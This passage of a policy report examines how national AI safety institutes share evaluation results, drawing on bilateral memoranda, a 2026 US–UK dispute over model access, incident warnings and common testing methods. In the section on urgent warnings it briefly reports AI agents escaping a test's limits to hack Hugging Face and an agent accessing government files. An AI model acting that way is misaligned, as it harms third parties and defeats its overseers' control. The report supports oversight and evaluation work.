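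Reports of cyber incidents show why the choice of recipient matters. Thurnherr puts detailed reports of incidents at AI companies in the "High Trust" category, because they could help someone steal a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks sharing information and incidents as its second most important priority. It envisages developers, major users of AI and governments exchanging such reports through a dedicated organisation with its own rules and technical systems. The two positions are compatible. Thurnherr objects partly because the Network, as it stood, was a poor forum for such sensitive material, and she accepts that less detailed reports might suit it.

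The developer's consent can also change what an institute can share. Thurnherr's first question requires an institute to judge what a company would consider sensitive, but the institute could often just ask. Before testing begins, the two could agree which details the institute may pass on, to whom and from what date. A company that agreed to this would have little reason to withdraw its cooperation later. Adan and colleagues warn that companies might be less willing to allow testing if they knew the institute would share the results, so an institute might have to accept narrow terms.

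A developer can consent to sharing its own secrets, but it cannot judge for other countries whether a leak would endanger them. It also has the most reason to refuse consent when the results are worst. To avoid giving developers a complete veto, an institute could reserve the right to send a short warning about severe dangers, without technical details, even if the developer objects.

Thurnherr's classes therefore work best for extreme cases, such as advice on setting up an institute, which is safe to share with almost anyone, or a company's model weights, which almost nobody should receive. Most evaluation results fall between these, and whether to share them may depend more on the recipient, the timing and the developer's consent than on the subject of the finding. Institutes without access to unreleased models need these results from their partners more than any other evidence.

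### Limits of the framework and changes since 2025

Thurnherr presents her framework as provisional and expects it to need frequent revision, because the institutes' access, the Network and the institutes' reliance on companies' goodwill could all change. She acknowledges that its categories are broad, so one evaluation result may be much more sensitive than another in the same category, and suggests that finer categories would reduce the number of unclear answers. She also calls for a better definition of research that could improve both safety and capabilities. The framework does not account for the time and money that sharing takes, or for the danger that institutes will all adopt the same methods and find it hard to change course.

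The Network's shift towards measurement in December 2025 has probably made sharing easier. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described the shift as a change of mandate. Much of this work falls under Thurnherr's "No Brainers", and the members have gone further than she proposed by making their evaluation guide public.

Her assumption that Britain and the United States both have privileged access is less secure since the White House restricted UK AISI in September 2026, although it later reversed the restriction, as Butcher reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). UK AISI may therefore sometimes have to ask its American partner for evidence it once obtained directly. The Canadian institute has signed a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian developer Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's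 *Question Period Note*, so it too may have a company's confidential information to protect.

UK AISI still depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 its director attributed its early access to "trusted relationships", according to Mint. Thurnherr's warning that an institute could lose its access by sharing carelessly therefore still applies, at least in Britain.

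## Bilateral agreements and control over access to models

Pairs of institutes usually use a memorandum of understanding to set out how they will share evidence. This is a written agreement that states what two governments or agencies plan to do together but creates no legal duties. A memorandum can settle how each partner treats the other's material, but it can't give either of them access to a model, because the developer decides that, sometimes under pressure from its own government. In September 2026 this limit led to a public dispute over what American developers could show UK AISI.

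### What a memorandum contains

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) gives the full terms of one such agreement, between the government departments responsible for the two institutes. Under it, their cooperation "may include" sharing information on risks, tools and evaluations, and coordinating their work on international guidelines and standards for testing. Most of the other areas listed are joint work: studies of synthetic content, research on how to measure AI systems, and research on safeguards for the most advanced ones. The departments also plan to help staff move between the institutes.

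The agreement sets only two deadlines. Each side has 30 days to name the officials in charge, and the two sides have 180 days to write a work plan. Almost everything else depends on later arrangements. Separate contracts cover intellectual property, for example, so institutes that wanted to build a testing tool together would have to negotiate again over who owned it.

The memorandum does not authorise either side to share classified information, and every exchange must comply with domestic law. Each side expects the other to keep what it receives confidential, unless the material is already public or the recipient obtained it elsewhere or developed it independently. A recipient that intends to disclose something to a third party will "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the sender and tell the third party that the material is confidential. If Australia wanted to show Singapore a Canadian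 method for testing safeguards, Canada would therefore have a chance to object, but the text does not expressly give it a veto.

The memorandum excludes classified material, so it does not cover the findings a government is most likely to classify, which are those that alarm it most. Australia and Canada can still share these through intelligence channels, which exist independently of the agreement, but two countries without such channels would have no obvious way to share them.

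The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Each side pays its own costs, and neither has to spend anything extra. If they disagree about its meaning, they consult each other and cannot take the matter to a court or another third party. The agreement is therefore low on obligation and delegation, although some procedures are quite precise.

Either side can end the agreement with six months' written notice, and the two then discuss how to handle unfinished matters. The notice period protects joint projects more than information sharing. A partner could stay in the agreement and share nothing, because no clause sets a minimum.

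### Three British agreements compared

UK AISI has partnerships with the American, Australian and Canadian institutes. The British and American governments agreed theirs on 1 April 2024, and it took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce. The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), describes the main commitments as things the institutes "intend to" do.

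Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, signed the agreement with Australia in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that Australia was still setting up its institute. The agreement also makes staff exchanges possible and focuses particularly on cyber-attacks and defences, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The UK's partnership with Canada dates from May 2024, and the two governments announced its renewal on 13 October 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

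The table sorts the clauses by the form of cooperation they describe.

| Form | US–UK, April 2024 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | UK–Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Share information across all the institutes' activities, within national laws and contracts | Share information on capabilities, risks and testing practice, as well as research findings | Hold regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; share lessons on resilience; use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting |
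| Coordination | Develop a shared approach to evaluations and a compatible programme of work; work with other governments on standards | Support the work of the Network | Agree priorities for common standards; explore coordinated evaluations |
| Joint work | Run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model; collaborate on technical research | Conduct joint research on measuring, testing and managing risks | Develop compatible security standards |
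| Depends on what the visitor does | Explore staff exchanges | Allow for staff exchanges | Explore staff exchanges |

The American agreement is the most ambitious about joint work, although the only test it promises is on a model that anyone can use, which the institutes could run without asking a developer for anything. They later went further and tested some models together before release. The agreement's clause on information sharing is very broad, but because it refers to contracts, developers have a large say in what the institutes can tell each other.

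Australia will probably receive more than it contributes at first. The Australian Government expects international cooperation to help it draw on foreign expertise and build its own technical capability. A partner in that position benefits from information sharing straight away, but it needs staff to contribute before it can take part in joint research.

The Canadian announcement is the most detailed about information sharing and the most tentative about testing. The governments will "establish" regular exchanges but are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations. They want compatible standards so that organisations can recognise and adopt good security practices, but this falls well short of mutual recognition.

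Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have long shared intelligence as the Five Eyes. Britain and Canada can send sensitive reports through the group's channels, using existing security arrangements to exchange material that an ordinary memorandum would exclude. The disadvantage is that only four of the Network's ten members belong to the group, which leaves out Japan, Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the EU. Some of these channels may include the United States, whose government has the most influence over the developers.

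### Why an institute may be unable to pass on what it knows

The voluntary agreements that give institutes early access to models may also restrict who else can see the test results. The companies that agreed to testing by US CAISI in May 2026 (Microsoft, Google and xAI) made the same commitment to UK AISI, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Even when both institutes have tested the same model, each may have to check its own agreement before sharing results with the other.

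Developers accept some sharing. Microsoft, for example, said it planned to share its testing priorities and methods through the Network. Methods reveal less about a company's product than results do, and a company that deals with several institutes benefits if they all test in similar ways.

Even the existence of a test can be confidential. In January 2026 Narayan answered a parliamentary question about whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers have since named some of the models the institute has tested, but a foreign institute cannot ask for the result of a test it doesn't know about.

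The developer's home government can also limit access. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both models, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a member of the House of Lords complained that the company had less than 90 minutes' notice. In the same debate, the UK government said that UK AISI had been able to examine both models before their release.

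UK AISI therefore had information about two models that people in Britain could no longer use. An export restriction on a model does not necessarily cover a report about it, but an institute that hopes to test the next American model has good reason not to risk sharing something the US government considers restricted. If UK AISI shared its findings with Japan, both the developer and the US government could penalise it, even though neither would be a party to any agreement between Britain and Japan.

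### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave access only to approved American organisations. IT Pro described this as the first time UK AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not explain the decision, but at the launch it said it was working with the US government to widen access for domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

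Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. They had no confirmation at the time.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had made a broader request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House did not reply to either outlet, and both companies declined to comment. The evidence for the request is good, but it comes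 from unnamed sources.

It is less clear whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but the launch came more than three weeks before Politico's report, and the reports do not include the date of the request. The administration official called the request "our policy with every new frontier model", while Bloomberg, in an article carried by Business Standard, called it a change of policy. UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits either description, since US agencies might have reviewed that model first.

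The reports also disagree about how much access UK AISI lost. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro reported that UK AISI would not get access to the new models, whereas Politico had described a request to wait. Neither company answered ITPro's questions.

| Model | UK AISI's access | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable (June) | Before release | A minister in the House of Lords, on the record |
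| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | None at launch | The institute's director, on the record; Anthropic said only US organisations had it |
| GPT-6 Astra (early September) | Before release | The director and the Cabinet Office, on the record |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | Unclear | Press reports, without confirmation from the companies |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Testing in progress by 12 October | Narayan, on the record |

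The US government's stated reason was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is a serious argument, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws gives its first holders an advantage for as long as the flaws remain, and defenders can use that time to repair them. Each additional holder, even an ally, also adds some risk of a leak. CNA pointed out that the request came after several incidents in which AI systems had broken into real computers.

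The British government did not publicly dispute the American right to go first. It stressed in a statement that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". The same software often runs in both countries, so a flaw that endangers an American hospital may also endanger a British one. If only US agencies know about the flaw, Britain stays exposed while the Americans fix it.

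Britain's experience supports both arguments. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that two government pilots used advanced AI to find and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that the government has cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. A short head start is clearly valuable to whoever gets it, and a delay of two or three weeks puts the country that has to wait at a considerable disadvantage.

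The effect of a US-first review on UK AISI depends largely on whether the developer also delays the model's release. If nobody can use the model until both governments have tested it, the review only delays UK AISI's testing. But American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 when UK AISI still had no access, so the institute could no longer find faults before launch. The exclusion could also hurt the United States, since UK AISI has found vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic have credited to it in their safety documents.

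On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Narayan said publicly that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He attributed this to weeks of talks with the US government and developers, including a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

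Narayan's statement confirms less than some of the headlines suggested. The only model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, is made by Google, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his words do not show that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He also spoke of retaining access, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost it more widely. The Politico and Telegraph reports appeared 17 days apart, but the restriction itself may have lasted longer.

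Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the new arrangement was, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", and added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models.

The White House could restrict UK AISI without breaking or ending the 2024 memorandum. The British summary of that agreement contains no promise of access to unreleased models, and the request went to the companies from an office outside US CAISI, the British institute's partner. A good working relationship between two institutes may help them share what they have, but it does not bind the rest of either government.

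More detailed terms could have helped a little. For example, the two governments could have agreed that a US-first review would last at most a week and that US CAISI would immediately warn UK AISI about severe dangers. Even a non-binding deadline would have given British officials something specific to cite. But a government that believed its own systems were at risk would probably ignore it, and a binding deadline would be hard to get from an administration that rejects most international rules on AI.

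### Urgent warnings

An institute that finds an immediate danger can alert the developer and its own government, but it has no comparable procedure for alerting other governments. The published accounts of Britain's three agreements include no duty to warn and no deadline for warnings. The Australia–Canada memorandum requires each side to name a contact, so an official with urgent news should know whom to call. The Five Eyes channels in the Canadian partnership can carry more sensitive reports, but most Network members are not part of them.

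Suppose UK AISI discovers that an unreleased American model can break into software that hospitals in many countries use. It could report the flaw to the software's maker without mentioning the model. An agreement with an AI developer protects the developer's information, which might not include a flaw in another company's product. The software's maker could then fix the flaw for all its customers, including those in countries that no intelligence channel reaches.

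This would not be enough if the model could find such flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Other governments would then need to know about the model itself, and UK AISI might need the developer's permission to tell them. UK AISI would save time if, before testing began, it had reserved the right to send a short warning.

AI security incidents can take months to become public. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government files through a health data portal. According to CNA, Australian officials disclosed the breach publicly on 23 September, at least 12 weeks later, though they may have known about it long before then. Narayan said that the Australian government knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider breach, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Even so, other governments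 with similar websites could have used an early warning to check their own systems.

Sometimes a developer does not know that there is anything to report. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a rule had required developers to report within 24 hours of discovery, the 24 hours would have started a week after the attack ended. Faster warnings therefore also depend on better monitoring of agents.

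Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack on 4 September. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether he thought they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient.

Other fields agree in advance on whom to notify in an emergency or how to describe what has happened. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain health threats by a deadline, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's common system for classifying nuclear incidents. In the United States, designated agencies also bring critical infrastructure operators together through standing channels.

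Mengesha argues that AI policy concentrates on preventing failures and neglects how organisations will respond together when prevention fails. Each organisation pays for its own preparations but everyone benefits, so they all tend to prepare too little. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments on climate cooperation, people invested less in avoiding a catastrophe when they did not know the danger threshold, even if they wanted the group to succeed.

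Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specific scenarios. Each would specify what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, an institute might file a plan to alert named governments within a day of finding that a released model could disable a power grid. If the authority found that no institute planned to alert Kenya, the institutes could correct this before an emergency.

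Mengesha thinks such transparency might substantially improve coordination even without legal commitments, which would suit institutes that cannot bind their governments. The proposal has difficulties, some of which Mengesha acknowledges. AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks, and companies resist fixed triggers because they want to keep their freedom to decide. A filed plan would also be little use if the institute's agreement with a developer prohibited the warning.

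Both governments have since begun to change their procedures. On 9 October the new US task force on AI said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If those reports go only to American authorities, other governments will still depend on the United States to tell them about incidents. The UK plans procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including steps to contain them and support the people affected. Narayan considers a breach of Britain's own defences "likely, if not inevitable".

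## Coordination on testing methods and division of work

Institutes can agree on how to test models without accessing unreleased ones or sharing confidential information. An American restriction like the one of September 2026 therefore does little to stop them from coordinating on methods, which is most of the coordination the Network has done so far.

### How one model gets several scores

Suppose institutes A, B and C test the same released model on the same 100 tasks, with five attempts at each. The model has a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others. A reports the share of all attempts that succeeded, about 20 per cent. B counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded and reports about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). C requires at least three successes in five attempts and reports about 6 per cent.

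All three figures are correct. A's figure describes a typical attempt, B's shows what a persistent attacker could achieve, and C's shows how far a user could rely on the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an agent with a high average may still be too unreliable to use.

The institutes could recalculate these scores in minutes if they had kept their raw results. Correcting for differences in how they ran the model would be harder, because they would have to run it again. Scores are affected by prompts, tools and the token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write during a task. A fault in the test software may even cause a failure. Companies that host the same model can also run versions of differing quality, for example because one has compressed the model to save computing power.

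Differences in budget are a particular problem for a network of rich and poor institutes. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that estimates of a model's cyber risk should always be read together with the computing budget used to produce them, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). UK AISI added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A small institute could therefore report a lower risk than a large one for the same model only because it had less to spend.

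### Why talk can settle the choice of a format

Institutes can avoid some of these problems by adopting a common format for running tests and reporting results. Suppose institutes A and B each have their own format. Each would prefer that both use its format, but would accept the other's to avoid having two. The table gives an invented value for each outcome, first for A and then for B.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
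|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's format** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's format** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the institutes cannot talk, each has to guess what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that A keeps its own format. B expects 2*p* from adopting A's format and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) from keeping its own. These are equal when *p* = ¾, and because the table is symmetrical, B's probability of keeping its own format is also ¾. With these probabilities, they end up with a common format only three times in eight, and each gets 1.5 on average.

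Talking first can benefit even the institute that gives way. If the two institutes agree on A's format, B gets 2 instead of 1.5. B also has no reason to break the agreement, since returning to its own format would reduce its payoff from 2 to 1. The institutes therefore need no treaty, inspector or penalty. They would need a stronger arrangement if each could gain by cheating, for example if they promised to exchange bad news but each preferred to receive it without sending any.

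Choosing a common format still favors one institute. If they choose A's format, A keeps its software, trained staff and archive of past results, while B has to convert its software and archive and retrain its staff, or lose the ability to compare new results with old ones. The two may argue for a long time over which format to use, even though both want a common one. One solution is to split the choices, for example by using A's format for reports and B's for logs.

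Talking works less well if one side has a strong reason to keep its own format. If keeping its format were worth 2.5 to B even when A used a different one, B would refuse A's format, and the only stable common choice would be B's. The EU AI Office may be in this position because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements for evaluations, including reproducibility. Members without such rules have more room to adapt, so they may have to make the changes.

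### From San Diego to the July guide

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began to settle on common methods in December 2025, when US CAISI hosted them in San Diego for workshops with researchers and companies. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and the five open questions. Five months later they completed *Best Practice*, their guide to automated evaluation. The table compares the points of agreement, as UK AISI set them out, with the practical advice that followed.

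| Agreed in February 2026 | Advice in the July 2026 guide |
|---|---|
| Set clear objectives | State the purpose, define what the test should measure and check that it does so |
| Make results transparent and repeatable | Keep full logs and record versions and settings |
| Fit elicitation to the purpose | Tune prompts on separate test items and document each change |
| Check quality even when resources are short | Start with small runs, read transcripts and check automated graders against people |
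| Strengthen validity | Report uncertainty and approximate real conditions of use |
| Report each evaluation separately | Little specific advice |
| Make headline findings easy to understand | Little specific advice; the interpretation of results is out of scope |
| Consider different languages and cultures | None |

Britain, as Network Coordinator, committed to lead the drafting of more detailed guidance. The UK government described the role as helping to shape work on rigorous measurement, and the institute's interim director said it would focus on supporting partners. Neither mentioned any power to make decisions for other members. A coordinator can still have considerable influence, because members who care more about having a common text than about which one they adopt will often accept the first reasonable draft.

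### What the guide asks evaluators to do

Evaluators should begin by stating why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. If one institute tests "cyber capability" with a quiz on computer security and another tests it with hands-on hacking, their results could disagree even if both tests are sound. Evaluators should also choose tests of suitable difficulty, since a test on which every model scores 98 per cent does not help to distinguish them. The guide's glossary defines preregistration as agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before work on the model begins.

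To keep results comparable, the guide fixes the grading, but it lets prompts vary when the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's score. If one evaluator spends two weeks finding good prompts for one model and another spends an afternoon on a second model, the gap between the scores may reflect effort more than capability. Evaluators should document every change they try, which lets readers see the difference in effort but only partly solves the problem. The members set no minimum effort and leave open whether versions of a test that use fewer resources count as good practice. Reporting a small budget helps others interpret a score, but it doesn't make the score comparable with one from a large budget.

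Evaluators should also keep the test items they use for tuning separate from those they use for the final result. The Network's guide calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 items, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with each prompt. If the results vary independently, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 63 per cent on average. Reporting that figure would overstate the model's ability by about 13 points, and the error would show up only on fresh items.

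Separating the items used for tuning from those used for the final result makes the result somewhat less precise. Under the guide's rule of thumb, an evaluator with a 100-item test keeps only 20 to 30 items for the final result. With 25 items and a score near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, too wide to distinguish most competing models. On a very large test, an evaluator could tune on a smaller share and keep many more items for the result.

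Evaluators should keep the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the test environment, and the records of any AI model that graded the answers. They should also note the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code, and all relevant settings. If two institutes get different scores, they could then compare their records to look for the cause. Without these records, they might have to repeat both tests.

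Evaluators should also check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, which helps catch a faulty copy of a model. However, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the test until the scores match no longer provides an independent check.

### An American foundation and a limited scope

The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, US CAISI's draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations, and refers readers to it for details on objectives, settings and code. That document was still an initial public draft in July. CAISI could revise it without the other members' agreement, and evaluators who followed the guide's references would then find different advice.

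The guide is meant for independent evaluators who use existing tests, many of whom will be new to the field. It is not binding, and the members do not promise to apply it to their own work.

The guide also leaves out much of the institutes' most important work, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of whether AI makes people better at dangerous tasks. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. UK AISI's findings on jailbreaks and multi-step cyber-attacks come from these harder kinds of test. The members have agreed first on the methods that are easiest to standardise. This is a sensible start, but it gives little indication of whether they can agree on the rest.

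### Coordination through software

Shared software can save evaluators some of the work of turning written guidance into code. UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot both send test items to models, handle errors and record the results, and both include many public benchmarks. Two institutes that run the same version of a benchmark in Inspect can start with the same questions and scoring code without negotiating each detail.

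Institutes that all use the same testing software, such as Inspect, can still get different results if they choose different budgets, settings or graders. Inspect lets evaluators swap components, so an institute can add a better grader of its own, but its scores may then no longer match its partners'. Whoever maintains the software also gains influence, because busy evaluators tend to keep the default settings. This influence is limited because Inspect is open source, so other institutes can change their own copies.

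The members recommended both programs, so neither Britain nor Singapore had to give up its own tool, but an evaluator cannot assume that scores from Moonshot and Inspect are comparable. Several members also influenced the wider set of methods. The guide draws on American draft practices, British advice on elicitation and a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications, and ISED points evaluators to an American template for reports. This resembles the solution of taking turns, although there is no sign that the members bargained for it.

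### Dividing the open questions

Members also divided up some of the questions they had left open in February, and Singapore, France and Canada each wrote about a different one. The EU AI Office's safety unit contributed a post that appears to be about the risks an evaluation should address. Nobody seems to have taken on the question of how flexible report templates should be, though the Canadian institute touched on it when it warned that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

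The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) defines a system as the complete product that a developer builds around a model, including its data, tools and safeguards. A model that invents facts might get a historical date wrong in a general test. The same weakness could lead a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, or an agent to pay the wrong refund. A high score on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a product built on the model is ready to use.

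The institute recommends that evaluators reproduce the conditions in which people will use the system. For example, they should test a medical documentation tool on summaries of consultations instead of multiple-choice questions. They should also look at how an agent reached its result. If the agent has a fixed workflow, they can check whether it used the right tools in the right order. If it can choose its own route, that check could penalise a correct solution, so they should look at milestones instead, such as whether it updated the right file.

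Testing a system for one particular use makes the results harder to compare with those of other systems. A hospital's documentation tool and a bank's chatbot need different data and different standards of success, so a score of 90 per cent for each would not show that they were equally safe. The Singapore institute acknowledges this and calls for shared reporting standards that allow comparison without oversimplifying the context. Until those exist, institutes can compare their testing methods more easily than their scores.

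The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited means to start from the decision they want to inform and ask which results would change it, according to UK AISI. It recommends beginning with light tests and going deeper if these produce a signal. This advice is practical but in tension with the British warning about light tests. A model that fails all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 10 per cent, and a larger budget might raise it further. A small institute can use light tests to find dangers, but if they find nothing, it may have reason to ask a better-funded partner to look again.

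The division of topics left some overlap. In February the EU AI Office and the European Commission's research centre had published a paper on how evaluations can inform people about risks without imposing an excessive burden, as the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) reported. The two papers may complement each other, since the EU paper starts from companies' duties under the AI Act and the French one from the limits on evaluators, but both have to address how much testing is enough.

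### The case for specialisation

Institutes could also divide the testing among themselves. Before the Network's first meeting, the European Commission expected work on joint tests to lead eventually to "complementary testing" among the members. *Safer together* suggests that some institutes could focus on incident response and others on technical evaluations, which would reduce competition for scarce staff and resources.

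Dividing the work could save a lot of staff time. Suppose a good set of tests in one risk area takes 8 staff-months to build and 2 to run on a new model. If three institutes all cover hacking, biology and persuasion, each needs 30 staff-months. If each takes one area, it needs only 10. Each could then use another 2 to repeat part of its partners' tests, for a total of 12, and would be more likely to catch a partner's mistakes. The partners would have to share their tests for this to work, so specialisation depends on some information sharing.

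Unequal access to unreleased models limits how institutes can divide testing, because only those with access can run the tests. Institutes without access could instead design tests for others to run. Japan's institute, for example, could write tests in Japanese for UK AISI to run before a model's release.

Different tasks suit different kinds of cooperation. In *Looking ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sort the possible links between UK AISI and the EU AI Office into collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. They think the two bodies, whose mandates overlap, would benefit particularly from developing standards together. Including separation is useful because an institute that relies on developers' goodwill may want to stay out of a regulator's investigations while still agreeing with the regulator on how to measure a model.

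### National interests and the move from safety to measurement

US CAISI has promised to advocate for US interests. It also takes part in the Network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). These national aims need not prevent coordination, since both institutes in the payoff table pursue their own interests and still gain from a common format. Advocacy becomes a problem if it leads the group to neglect risks that matter more to other members.

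The scope of the July guide is a small sign of American influence. NIST presented the February list as practices for automated evaluations, while UK AISI presented it as a consensus on AI evaluations in general, and the July guide has the narrower scope. But automated tests were also a natural starting point for the guide's audience of new evaluators, so this does not show that the American view prevailed over British objections.

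The new name suggests a larger narrowing, from safety to measurement. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places the change in a wider trend. NIST's consortium of companies and universities dropped the word in May 2026 but evidently kept some of the safety work. Its six task groups still include one on risks and impacts and another on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

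One argument for the change is that "safety" had become too vague. *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*, published by the AI auditing company BABL AI, describes a move from "sometimes ambiguous" ideas of safety to technical evaluation. Better measurement can also serve safety directly. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that UK AISI criticised many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users' wishes, for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Governments that act on flawed tests could restrict a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

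Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares AI policy today to regulating road safety without agreed crash tests or a shared definition of a car. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, considers the Network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. She also wants to link it to the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries can help define what the institutes measure.

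The main argument against the change is that institutes cannot decide what is worth measuring through measurement alone. The members acknowledge part of this problem in their guide, warning that automation can favour qualities a machine can easily score over those evaluators care about. They have also not agreed on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an explanation of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. An institute could follow the guide closely and still produce a precise, comparable score unrelated to any serious danger.

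Measurement seems a reasonable basis for coordination, because countries that disagree about acceptable risk can still use the same test. That benefit would not justify dropping the harder tests from the agenda, and the planned guidance on agents will be an early indication of whether they have been dropped.

### Whether institutes follow the guide

There is no public evidence yet that institutes have changed their tests because of the guide, which is only about three months old. UK AISI predicted that agreement on methods "should" make evaluations more comparable. Members do not have to report whether they follow the guide, and they set up no procedure for checking. Evidence that UK AISI and US CAISI follow it closely would prove little about its effect, since much of the advice comes from their existing practice.

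Several institutes could provide better evidence by testing the same released model on the same benchmark, first with their usual methods and then according to the guide. If the largest gap between their scores fell from, say, 15 points to 5, the guide would have made their results more comparable, though every institute might still be underestimating the model's abilities.

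## Joint testing: what it produced and what it cost

Members of the Network have run three joint testing exercises, and Korea and Singapore have run another test together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise by the Network as of October 2026. The participants mainly wanted to improve their methods, so they published little about how dangerous any particular model is. After the pilot, they also stopped disclosing which model received which score.

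| Test | Models | Participants | Members not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Singapore, UK, US | The other seven; unnamed members gave "input" |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, UK | US |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two in each of two strands, names withheld | The same nine | US |
| Korea–Singapore, 2026 | Three, names withheld | Korea, Singapore | Bilateral test |

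The United States had a small part in the later exercises. Adan and colleagues record some American input on cybersecurity in February 2025, but rate the evidence for it as low. In July 2025 the participants used US CAISI's published software for one set of hacking tasks.

### The pilot of 2024

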